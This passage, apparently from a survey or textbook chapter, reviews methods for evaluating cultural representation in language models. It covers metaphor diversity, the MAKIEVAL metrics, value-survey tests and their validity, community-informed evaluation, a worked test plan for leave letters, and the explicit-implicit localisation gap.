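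The stories generated from "Ignorance is bliss" also lost the proverb's meaning. The English version produced a story about an entrepreneur who learns that ignoring risks is dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of the proverb. The Portuguese version produced one about an artist in Tokyo who learns woodblock printing from his grandmother. The researchers counted both pairs as preserving the lesson, so a high similarity score is poor evidence that a story has kept a proverb's meaning.

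The study provides less evidence about how often stories lose cultural detail. Alshaalan and colleagues report that 96% of the 500 top-ranked pairs differed in which characters drive the action. But their ranking formula gave extra points for such differences, so the figure does not describe the whole collection. The main instruction also asked for "modern, and culturally neutral" stories, so a model that left out cultural details such as falcons was following the instruction. When the researchers allowed any style and setting, the paired stories differed more. They did not ask readers from any of the cultures to judge the results.

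### Metaphors for death

Metaphors are short, so it is easy to sample many of them from a model. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Death is like…" for five concepts. They named one of five countries or none, and collected 20 answers for each pairing of a concept with a country or with no country, 600 in total. When they named a country, they asked for a culturally grounded metaphor and told the model to avoid "tourist clichés and shallow stereotypes".

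To measure variety, they averaged the distance between every two answers in a set:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\text{sim}(m_i,m_j)\bigr)$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are two of the *n* metaphors. With 20 metaphors there are 190 pairs. A score near 0 means that the model kept giving much the same answer. The table shows the scores for two of the concepts.

| Concept | India | China | United States | Brazil | Japan | No country |
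|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.210 | 0.191 |
| Success | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.092 | 0.225 |

Seventeen of the 20 Indian metaphors for death described a clay pot shattering and the air inside merging with the sky. The image comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy that regards the self and ultimate reality as one. Most of the Chinese metaphors for death described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an image from an old idiom. The Indian metaphors for success ranged from stepwells to handwoven cloth and musical training.

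The pot and the leaf are not tourist clichés, but India also has Muslims, Christians and Hindus of other schools, and a model would give nearly all of them the same pot image. Naming a country can therefore make a model's imagery narrower as well as more local.

Chang and colleagues also compared the metaphors produced when no country was named with those for each named country. They concluded that these default metaphors often lean towards the United States, but the evidence is mixed. The default metaphors were significantly closer to the American ones than to another country's in six of 20 comparisons, five of which concerned death or time. They were closer to the other country's in two, and there was no clear difference in the other 12. All the answers were in English, which may have pulled the default towards America, and the researchers tested only one model.

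### MAKIEVAL's four measures

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAKIEVAL*, developed an automatic way to score the cultural items in open-ended writing. A model writes about 50 words on, say, a person from China having dinner. GPT-4o-mini picks out the foods, and a program looks each one up in Wikidata, a public database that gives a thing the same identifier in every language. The program can then calculate four measures:

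- Granularity is how specific the items are. In its simplest form, it is the share that are specific ("dosa") and not general ("bread").
- Diversity is the number of different items.
- Cultural specificity is the share of items that Wikidata links to the culture in the request.
- Consensus is the overlap between answers in two languages. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the two sets of items, it is

$$\text{Consensus}(A,B) = \frac{|Q_A \cap Q_B|}{|Q_A \cup Q_B|}$$

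Suppose a model writes about an Indian woman's breakfast, once in English and once in Hindi. (Both answers are invented, and the second is in translation. Idli are steamed rice cakes, dosa are thin pancakes, vada are fried lentil rings and sambar is a lentil stew.)

> English: The scent of exotic spices fills Kavya's colourful kitchen as she enjoys idli, dosa, vada and sambar, the true taste of India.

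> Hindi: The gas runs out before the sambar is ready, so Kavya eats her idli with ketchup and misses the bus anyway.

The first answer lists spices, idli, dosa, vada and sambar. Only "spices" is a general term, and it isn't tied to a particular country. The second answer lists sambar, idli and ketchup, so the two answers share two of the six distinct items.

| Measure | English answer | Hindi answer |
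|---|---|---|
| Granularity | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Diversity | 5 | 3 |
| Cultural specificity | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Consensus (both answers together) | 2/6 = 0.33 | |

The English answer scores higher on diversity and cultural specificity, but it reads like a hotel brochure because it treats Kavya's own spices as exotic, which she would not. The Hindi answer could come from someone who has cooked in such a kitchen. Mentioning ketchup lowers its specificity score, and the empty gas cylinder earns no credit because it isn't food.

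Real scores are based on 500 answers per request, so they are much steadier than those in this example. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models in 13 languages, covering 19 countries and regions and six topics, such as food, clothing and books. In one set of 500 English answers about an American reading a favourite book, 499 named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Those answers would score almost perfectly on cultural specificity, but their diversity score was close to 1, the lowest possible for answers that name anything.

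Diversity was slightly higher on average when the request was in the country's own language (26.5 items against 23.6), with many exceptions. Consensus was about 0.2 for the three larger models. Higher consensus is not always better, because a model that named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in every language would score 1.

Zhao and colleagues designed the measures for concrete things, not for values or moral reasoning. Developers can use them to find repetition and missing items in thousands of texts with little effort. A reader has to judge whether a text treats those items as an insider would.

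### Reading a story in layers

A reader can separate the local details from the rest of a story by checking one layer at a time. Take this invented outline, typical of the stories that Rettberg and Wigers describe:

> Priya returns from Mumbai to her village near Lucknow and finds that the young people have forgotten the haldi, an ancient Indian ceremony. Her grandmother tells her that turmeric is the golden heart of India. Priya organises a haldi festival, and the village becomes a beacon of hope.

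1. **Surface detail.** Check the names, places, food and clothes, then swap them for another country's. If Ingrid can return from Oslo and revive a midsummer dance with no other changes, the details are only decoration. Here she can.
2. **Plot.** Summarise the story in a sentence without names, and do the same for about ten of the model's stories for other countries. "A woman comes home and saves her village with a festival" will probably turn up again.
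3. **Motive.** Ask why each character acts and whether people there would find the reason convincing. These villagers could hardly forget the haldi while their cousins kept getting married.
4. **Imagery.** Ask who would think of each comparison. "The golden heart of India" sounds like an advertisement. Someone who has been to a haldi might think of stained clothes.
5. **Symbols.** Ask insiders what each symbol means in this situation. Without a bride or groom to receive it, the turmeric at a public festival loses its meaning.
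6. **Audience.** Mark every explanation that the characters and local readers would not need, such as "an ancient Indian ceremony". A few may help foreign readers, but if they run through the whole story, the model has written it for tourists.

The outline would do well on cultural specificity because Lucknow, Mumbai and the haldi are all Indian, but it fails at every layer beneath these surface details. In another idea, two sisters who have not spoken for a year meet at their cousin's haldi, where they have to take turns with the same bowl of turmeric. This idea has fewer Indian details, but the ceremony drives the plot, so replacing it with a midsummer dance would mean rewriting the scene.

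A story doesn't have to be local at every layer. If Anita asks for a science-fiction story set in Lucknow, its plot may draw more on Hollywood than on any Indian tradition, and she may like it that way. The reader should record where each layer seems to come from before deciding whether that suits the request.

Insiders can find errors that this kind of reading would miss. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Dave and colleagues (2025) recruited 108 people with lived experience of 71 regions of India to annotate stories that six models wrote in 14 languages. The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories, though this figure doesn't show how much of each story was wrong. Errors were more common in languages with fewer digital resources and in stories set on the edges of cities.

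### Sacred and sensitive symbols

A mistake about a god is usually more harmful than one about breakfast, because it can offend people or mislead them about their own religion. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 Bangladeshi Hindus about their experiences with generative AI. Many of their concerns were about pictures and videos, which are weak evidence of how a language model writes.

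| Medium | Problems that participants described |
|---|---|
| Text | ChatGPT answered a question about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, with information about the god Rama. Systems gave a Sanskrit word one fixed meaning, or explained caste as a matter of "qualities and duties" and ignored how people inherit and enforce it. |
| Still images | Rama had pale skin, although the *Ramayana* describes him as dark. Hanuman, who is also wise and compassionate, nearly always looked angry. Tantra, a Hindu tradition with its own philosophy and discipline, looked satanic. |
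| Video | Krishna gave romantic advice that is not in the *Bhagavad Gita*. The goddess Lakshmi threatened bad luck to anyone who did not share the clip. |

Errors are harder to see in text than in images. Anyone who knows the *Ramayana* can object to an image of a pale Rama, but a reader who asks what a Sanskrit word means may be given one meaning and never learn that it has others. One participant felt that AI systems favoured stories about gods in human form over Advaita's more abstract philosophy. But Chang and colleagues' clay pots came from Advaita, so which tradition a model draws on may depend on the question.

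The interviews show what can go wrong and why it matters to believers, but not how often it happens. Participants described outputs they remembered, from various systems, between 2024 and 2026. Some participants also valued AI. One woman with little scriptural training used it to find verses that applied to stress at the office. A man used it to learn about scriptures that caste rules forbade him to touch.

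Their experiences complicate proposals to put sacred subjects off limits. In *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries for Google. The share who said some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. Religion and tradition came up in every country. The researchers propose that systems never produce certain rituals, prayers and depictions of the divine, and that they produce other religious material only when they can ensure accuracy.

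They call the answers a "significant global consensus", but "yes" outnumbered "no" in only four countries, including Cameroon, which had just 56 respondents. The survey asked about AI representation in general, so it cannot show whether people object to a written explanation of a prayer as much as to a picture of a god. A ban on prayers could stop believers from looking up the words of their own prayers.

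For images, *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes a less sweeping method. Cultural experts from a community look at 16 AI images of an object and say whether each can be shown, needs improvement or cannot be shown. They give their opinions individually before discussing them as a group. A tester could use the same three ratings for text and rate each use of a symbol separately. The same readers might accept an explanation of a prayer, ask for changes to a story that includes it, and reject a joke about it.

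Das and colleagues recommend that systems identify the tradition an explanation comes from, offer several readings where believers disagree, and avoid speaking as a god. The last rule needs an exception for drama, because actors have long played Krishna on stage and screen. If Anita asks for a school play about him, the model can write his lines. If she asks what Krishna would tell her to do about the job in Pune, it should point her to relevant verses and explain how different traditions interpret them, without answering in his voice.

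## Making a cultural test that can be trusted

A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it measures what the tester says it measures. Cultural tests can lack either quality. The clearest examples are value surveys, which researchers designed for people and now give to language models.

### Placing a model on a map of values

The World Values Survey asks people in about 120 countries and territories about religion, authority, family and politics. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, combined its data with a European survey and gave ten of the questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The questions covered subjects such as the importance of God, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. The method has four steps:

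1. Tell the model that it is "an average human being" and ask it the ten questions. Repeat this with variations such as "typical person" and "world citizen".
2. Convert the ten answers into two coordinates, using the formula that survey researchers use for countries. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values.
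3. Average the model's positions over all the variations.
4. Measure the distance on the map between the model *m* and each country *c*:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

Tao and colleagues found that all five models they tested had values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The distance between GPT-4o's values and Finland's was 0.20, compared with 4.10 for Jordan's. When they told GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country, its answers moved closer to that country's values in 71% of cases.

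They warn against reading too much into this. People's answers to value surveys correlate with what they do, but we can't assume the same of a model. GPT-4o's position near Finland does not show that it could write a good Finnish letter of condolence. The method is still popular. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts 101 of the survey's questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models.

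### Prompts that change the answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such results hold when the question format changes slightly, using opinion questions rather than Tao and colleagues' map. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They then reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's number instead of its words. These changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

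The answer format can also determine whether a model appears to have a preference. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when the scale had four points and no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time when a fifth, neutral point was added. Neither format necessarily shows what the model would do in practice, since developers may have trained it to give the neutral answer.

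Khan and colleagues also told models to answer as people from particular countries. Depending on the prompt, the models' answers were on average 1.94 or 6.14 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from one another. This comparison is probably too harsh because it appears to compare single answers from a model with national averages, which smooth out individual differences. A real Jordanian's answer of "very important" could also be further from Jordan's average than France's average is.

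How a tester selects the model's answers matters too. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small models with survey data. When a Mistral model reasoned first and gave its single most likely answer, its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.188. When Libovický sampled many answers, it was 0.022. For comparison, the difference between Germany and Iran is 0.069, and Western countries differ from one another by 0.009 to 0.024. Depending on the selection method, the same model could therefore appear further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans, or about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are.

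A model can also match a country's average answers without matching how answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society may also tend to hold traditional views about mothers. When Mistral came closest to the American averages, the correlations between its answers differed more from the American ones than those of any two countries in the study differed from each other.

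Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, returned to Tao and colleagues' map with twelve models, most of them small. For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

In 49 of 117 cases, the variation between repeated answers plus the variation between 30 wordings of the prompt exceeded the variation between models. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan, while another model hardly moved.

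The name $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is misleading, because the ratio measures differences between models, not countries. It could be high even if twelve models all gave steady, similar and very Western answers. A high ratio therefore means that a tester can tell the models apart, but it doesn't rule out a shared leaning. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, so the broad Western lean is much better supported than any claim that a model is "closest to Finland".

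A tester can limit the effect of prompts by keeping a survey's original wording, trying several tones, and showing the options in both orders. Samples should be large enough to report a spread as well as an average. The tester should also record "no preference" and refusals separately. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, which should not be counted as a stable opinion. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the method in advance, so that nobody can try ten formats and publish only the most striking result.

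### What surveys can still show

The strongest recent defence of this kind of test relies on rankings rather than exact scores. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable options that express opposing values. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when the researchers changed the model's role, the topic, the language or the randomness setting. But the models stayed in broadly the same order, more consistently than chance alone could explain.

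That ranking could still come from a bias in the test. In 141 scenarios, a simple check of the wording could identify the answer that raised the score, and in 129 of those it was the second option. The main test always showed the options in the same order, so a model that tended to pick the second one would score high under every condition, and its rank would stay stable because of that habit. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped. They also have no human results for comparison.

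Other evidence suggests that people's survey answers reflect something real about them. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that direct survey answers predicted choices in concrete scenarios for most of the values studied, and took this as a sign that the scenarios track human responses. *The Culture Within* compares how similar 43 countries are inside three models with how similar they are in the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographical distance. This is evidence that models represent which countries resemble each other, but it doesn't show which values they apply by default.

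The weak point of a cultural test is that a model's survey answers may not match its other behaviour. *STONIC* (2026) tests values through ratings, choices and free writing, and keeps the results separate because an average would hide the differences. Didenko and colleagues report that the typical correlation between its questionnaire and free-text results was only 0.04, based on 14 model configurations. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also found that questionnaire answers often differ from open-ended replies.

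A model can also score well by giving answers near the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country clustered there, so a country that really is near the middle will look well represented by accident. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten recent models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The two models with the highest agreement scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the two that tended to choose the midpoint. Testers should always calculate the score a model would get by choosing the midpoint every time.

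Surveys are therefore a reasonable way to compare models' broad leanings under one fixed format, but a poor way to judge whether a model can help Anita write to Mr Sharma.

### Countries and the people in them

Many tests use a country to stand for a culture. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed 57 papers and found that 36% used nationality to decide who belonged to a culture. In 28%, the researchers admitted that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group.

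Countries are still meaningful categories. When Wightman and colleagues tried to predict how closely each respondent's answers would match a model's, country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, at least as much as 15 social factors together, including education, income and religion. Country and social factors combined explained 28% to 43%. The gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers adjusted the national samples to have similar social profiles. On a narrower set of questions about personal values, however, country mattered much less for most models.

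A test should therefore use both kinds of information. The tester should describe a community as "government clerks in Lucknow" rather than "Indians", and should also record readers' age, religion and rank, in case the model serves one group badly despite a good overall score.

Even people in a narrow group disagree about some things. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, to compare models with people in ten countries. The method estimates a group's shared answers and how strongly its members agree on them. On religious values in five ethnically diverse countries, the models' shared answers matched people's on every question, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, the models matched people on fewer than half of the questions and still agreed with one another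 more. The models would have passed a test on religion that scored only the majority answer, and the test would have missed their exaggerated agreement.

The size of that exaggeration is uncertain because the 60 answers from the "group" of models were not independent. They came from ten models answering six prompts each, and several of the models belonged to the same families.

The remedy is to keep every reader's rating and compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers. Hershcovich and colleagues add that a reader can disagree with an interpretation but still recognise that it is well supported. They propose judging factual errors, quality of support and plausibility separately. For example, two readers might disagree about whether Anita should take the job in Pune, but agree that a reply misdescribes her parents' objection.

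### Translated questions and model judges

Translation can change a question's difficulty or meaning. In GYROval, Didenko and colleagues compared the length of each Russian translation with the English original. Five of the 225 translations had unusual lengths, including one with less than a third as many words as the original. A length check is a quick way to find text that may be missing, but it can't detect a polite word that has become rude. To catch that kind of change, researchers should ask a speaker who hasn't seen the original to explain what the translated question means.

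Hershcovich and colleagues warn that translated rating terms may no longer measure the same thing, and they want evidence that the scales are comparable before anyone pools the scores. It is often safer to have members of each community write their own questions and to report each community's results separately.

Using models as judges threatens a cultural test's validity because the judges may share the faults of the models they judge. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audits bias between individualism and collectivism, using models to score the replies without human annotators. If the judges also leaned towards individualism, they could score an individualist reply as neutral.

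High overall agreement with people does not rule this out. If 6% of the letters contain "do the needful", a judge could be wrong about every one of them and still match human readers on 94% of letters. The tester should check the judge separately on texts with local features, including good letters by members of the community and bad letters with the right vocabulary.

Models may also write the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the GYROval scenarios and was one of the 20 models that took the test. In their review of the field, Pawar and colleagues describe CultureLLM, which used language models to rephrase World Values Survey questions as additional training data. A model trained on such data may do better on the survey without writing better letters. Testers can reduce this risk by using new questions and keeping them private.

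### Does a benchmark turn culture into trivia?

Some critics think better questions would not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues object to databases of statements such as "in this group, this belief is widely accepted", often collected from social media. For example, people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", so saying "pop" is evidence that someone is from the Midwest. But once everybody knows the association, people can repeat it, joke about it or exaggerate it. A system that collects statements about Midwesterners therefore learns what people say about them, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can only learn stereotypes.

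That conclusion holds for gossip but not for every source. Shopping lists written by Midwesterners would show how often they write "pop", whatever others say about them. It is therefore better to use texts that members wrote for their own purposes. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that much of this research should aim for localisation, which means adapting a system to its users and setting. This is a more modest goal than claiming that the system understands a culture, and it is easier to test.

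Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, objects that models average out differences into generic expressions. The name comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, to simplify, that "Respected Sir", "Sir" and "Dear Sir" have scores of 2, 1 and 0 as openings for a letter. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. It favours the first opening, but it doesn't blend the three or remove the least likely one. "Dear Sir" disappears only if the tool always picks the most likely opening, or if training makes the score for "Dear Sir" much lower. "Softmaxing" is a good metaphor for what people see in finished products, but the softmax function itself doesn't cause it.

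Mwesigwa also proposes that evaluators begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of what it is. For example, deference matters when Anita writes to Mr Sharma but not when she asks for a spreadsheet formula. The essay gives no procedure for testing this, but a tester can include requests where the convention would be out of place, as the taarof test does.

Jones, in *Culture machines*, makes the stronger claim that the mathematics behind language models will always make them prone to stereotyping and oversimplification, however diverse their training data. Jones illustrates this with the stereotyped speech and attitudes that models produce when they play different personas.

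The persona examples show that models do stereotype, but the argument does not prove that they must. Every description of a culture leaves things out, including an anthropologist's, so simplification alone doesn't set models apart. Stereotyping is different because it applies a generalization to someone it doesn't fit. A probabilistic model can adjust its answer to the details it receives, and the mathematics doesn't force it to treat a Muslim clerk in Lucknow as the average Indian.

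Karouzos and colleagues found that closely related models can lose very different amounts of variety depending on their post-training. This also counts against a purely mathematical explanation of the loss, since it shows that developers' choices matter too.

A weaker version of Jones's claim still holds. Models have little evidence about customs that people seldom write down, and a short prompt gives them few details. A tester could check this version against the strong one by sending the same request with no background, a little and a lot. The strong claim would be wrong if enough detail made stereotypes as rare as they are in people's own writing, and better supported if their frequency levelled off well above that.

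Jones also points out that guardrails against stereotyping can make culture and ethnicity invisible. A model can avoid every stereotype by never mentioning anything local, so a test that rewards the absence of stereotypes needs a separate score for specificity.

### Thick evaluation

*The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) builds on the distinction between thin and thick description that Geertz illustrated with a wink. A thin evaluation checks what anyone can observe, such as whether a picture contains the right building, while a thick one examines what the picture means to the people it shows.

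The researchers worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants first wrote prompts from their own experience, such as a prompt for an image of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. Each then commented alone on the resulting images, and later joined a four-hour workshop with others from the same country. The researchers chose not to define a "good representation".

Accuracy was only one of several things participants cared about. Their judgements also depended on their own social position, on discussion with others, and on how the wider world talks about their cultures. A questionnaire written in advance by outsiders would probably have missed some of these criteria.

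The study concerned images, but the case for letting members choose the criteria applies equally to text. However, a developer can't hold a workshop for every new version of a model, and a confident speaker may sway the group. The 37 participants were also chosen for their diversity, so their answers can't show how common an opinion is. Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluation to work alongside thin evaluation, not replace it. It makes sense to choose the criteria in workshops and then have a blind panel do the scoring.

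### A test plan for leave letters

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can write leave requests in English for clerks in Lucknow's government offices. The figures in this plan are invented.

1. **Choose the criteria.** Hold a workshop with eight clerks and officers. Before they see any output, they write down what a good letter should and should not contain. *Back to the Communities* (2025) describes a similar step for testing images.
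2. **Write the items.** The same group writes 40 requests, covering weddings, illness, exams and festivals. Ten are messages to a friend in the office who could cover a shift, where "Respected Sir" would be ridiculous.
3. **Collect comparison texts.** Twenty other clerks, working without AI, each answer two of the requests. They also all answer one extra request, for two days off to attend a cousin's wedding.
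4. **Run the model.** It answers each of the 40 requests once and the extra request 20 times. The developer fixes the prompts and settings beforehand and may not pick the best replies.
5. **Recruit a blind panel.** Six clerks and six officers from other offices read the 80 main letters in random order and in the same typeface. Three clerks and three officers rate each letter, and nobody sees both answers to the same request. At the end, readers guess which letters came from a model. If they are usually right, the panel was not really blind.
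6. **Score four things separately.** Readers rate appropriateness and specificity from 1 to 5, and the developer converts the averages to a scale from 0 to 100. They also underline anything that reduces the writer to a cliché, and a letter counts as stereotyped if two readers underline the same words. For variety, readers sort the 20 wedding letters from each source into groups that make the request in the same way. The score is the effective number of groups, calculated as for CROQ's countries, as a percentage of 20.
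7. **Check agreement.** A common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two readers' ratings of the same letter, and $D_e$ is the average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole set. If $D_o$ is 0.6 and $D_e$ is 1.5, alpha is 0.60. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

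The developer should calculate alpha for clerks and officers separately as well as together. If each group agrees internally but the groups disagree with each other, they probably have different standards, and the report should give both scores. If alpha is below 0.5 within both groups, the question is probably unclear, and the developer should rewrite it before checking which letters came from the model. Alpha can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly every letter gets the same rating, as may happen with stereotyping. The report should therefore include the plain percentage of agreement too.

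The developer also fixes the pass rule before collecting any ratings. To pass, the model must score no more than five points below the clerks on each of appropriateness, specificity and freedom from stereotypes, and show at least three-quarters as much variety as they do.

| Invented scores, 0–100 | Clerks | Model | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 84 | 94 | 79 | Pass |
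| Specificity | 78 | 90 | 73 | Pass |
| Freedom from stereotypes | 97.5 | 80 | 92.5 | Fail |
| Variety | 40 | 38 | 30 | Pass |
| Average | 74.9 | 75.5 | not used | |

On the average score, the model narrowly beats the clerks. But readers found stereotypes in eight of its 40 letters, compared with one of the clerks'. Seven of the eight came from the ten requests made by people with Muslim names. The model added a pious phrase to requests for time off to see a dentist or visit a bank, which none of the clerks did for the same requests. To find out whether the names alone caused this, the developer can resend those ten requests with only the names changed.

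## Drawing out cultural knowledge by prompting and steering

In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "orange", although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When they asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered "green". The model could produce the local fact, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

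A fact that a model has learned but doesn't use is an easier problem for a developer than a missing fact, which has to come from outside the model. The unused fact may need only a better prompt or steering, which changes the model's internal activations.

### Measuring the gap

The explicit–implicit localisation gap puts a number on this problem. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{explicit}} - A_{\text{implicit}}$$

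where $A_{\text{explicit}}$ is the share of local answers when the question is in English and begins with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey", and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ is the share when the question is in Turkish and names no country. A model that picks the local answer 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a gap of 0.30.

Veselovsky and colleagues measured the gap for seven models in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most of their questions offer a local answer and an American one. For example, a model has to choose between rakı and whiskey as the most common alcoholic drink "around here", or between Sergey and Bill as the user's more likely name.

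The gap ranged from 0.07 for GPT-4o in Turkish to 0.68 for Aya Expanse 8B in Bengali. Larger models generally did better. The average gap was 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.20 for the 70B version.

The formula compares prompts that differ in language as well as context, so a model that reads Bengali badly will show a gap even if it treats Bengali as a good clue to the culture. Aya's figure is also doubtful because its gaps in the five languages average about 0.30, while a second set of results in the same paper implies an average of 0.07. The researchers may have treated invalid answers differently in the two sets of results, since Aya often failed to give a usable answer without context.

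Refusals also affect the results. Without a named country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about the user's city and 32% of those about the user's name. The formula counts a refusal as a failure to localise, but declining to guess where someone lives is often sensible. This matters most for questions in English, where GPT-4o's gap was 0.34. A user who writes in English could be in India or Britain, so the language alone was not a good reason to choose the American answer.

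Putting a single local word before the question, such as "baklava", "lira" or "Istanbul" for Turkey, cut the average gap across all models and languages from about 0.28 to 0.15, although the gap rose slightly in three of the 35 combinations. Telling the model which language the user spoke, without naming a country, also worked well for some models. GPT-4o's share of local answers rose from 78% to 89%, the same as with the country named. Llama 3.1 8B's share rose only from 56% to 65%, well below the 90% it reached when the prompt named the country.

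### What naming the country costs

Cultural prompting, or naming the relevant culture or country in the instruction, is the simplest way to close the gap. Its drawback is that it tends to make replies to open-ended writing requests more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 writing requests, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 replies to each. When the prompt named a country, the average embedding similarity between Gemma-2-9B's replies rose from 0.337 to 0.368. The two Llama models and the larger Gemma model showed similar rises. For GPT-4o, similarity rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance.

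The replies also became more stereotyped, according to GPT-4o, which compared them in pairs. One likely reason is that a model treats the country as a subject to write about. One request asked for an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old, which needs no local detail. A user who mentions living in Turkey may not want the answer to mention a Turkish market.

The same thing happens with images. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examines language models that rewrite a user's request before an image generator receives it. When the context was Finland, the models added snow, pine and birch even to requests about advertising, politics or family life.

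Naming a country in the prompt can also fail to bring a model's answers closer to that country's culture. Tao and colleagues found that it usually moved GPT-4o's survey answers towards those of the country's people, and *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same for five open-weight models, with some distance remaining. Results for newer models are more mixed. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measures how far models' answers lie from six countries' cultural scores. Each cell in the table gives this distance without and then with a prompt for that country, and lower is better.

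| Country | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 → 98 | 87 → 83 |
| Japan | 252 → 98 | 255 → 253 |
| Iran | 154 → 126 | 202 → 203 |
| India | 168 → 81 | 187 → 128 |
| France | 153 → 209 | 205 → 159 |
| China | 258 → 180 | 237 → 181 |

The prompt for Japan changed DeepSeek's answers greatly but hardly changed GPT-5's. The prompt for France moved DeepSeek's answers further from France's scores. With the prompt for Iran, GPT-5's answers were much closer to China's scores (a distance of 84) than to Iran's (203). A developer who adds a country's name to a prompt therefore needs to check the effect for each country and model.

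### Does it help to ask in the local language?

In earlier results, models handled taarof better in Persian than in English, but GPT-4.1 answered questions about Ireland worse in Irish. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Masked Advantage*. A local language may give a model better access to local knowledge, but the model may also understand that language less well than English, and a raw score shows only the net effect of the two.

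To separate the two, they gave 79 models multiple-choice questions in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions depended on local culture and others did not. They estimated each model's ability with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability in that language and on that type of question, and *b* is the question's difficulty. They then calculated

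$$\text{knowledge gap} = (\theta_{\text{local}}-\theta_{\text{English}})_{\text{cultural}} - (\theta_{\text{local}}-\theta_{\text{English}})_{\text{general}}$$

The second bracket measures how much worse the model is at the language in general. Subtracting it leaves any extra benefit on cultural questions.

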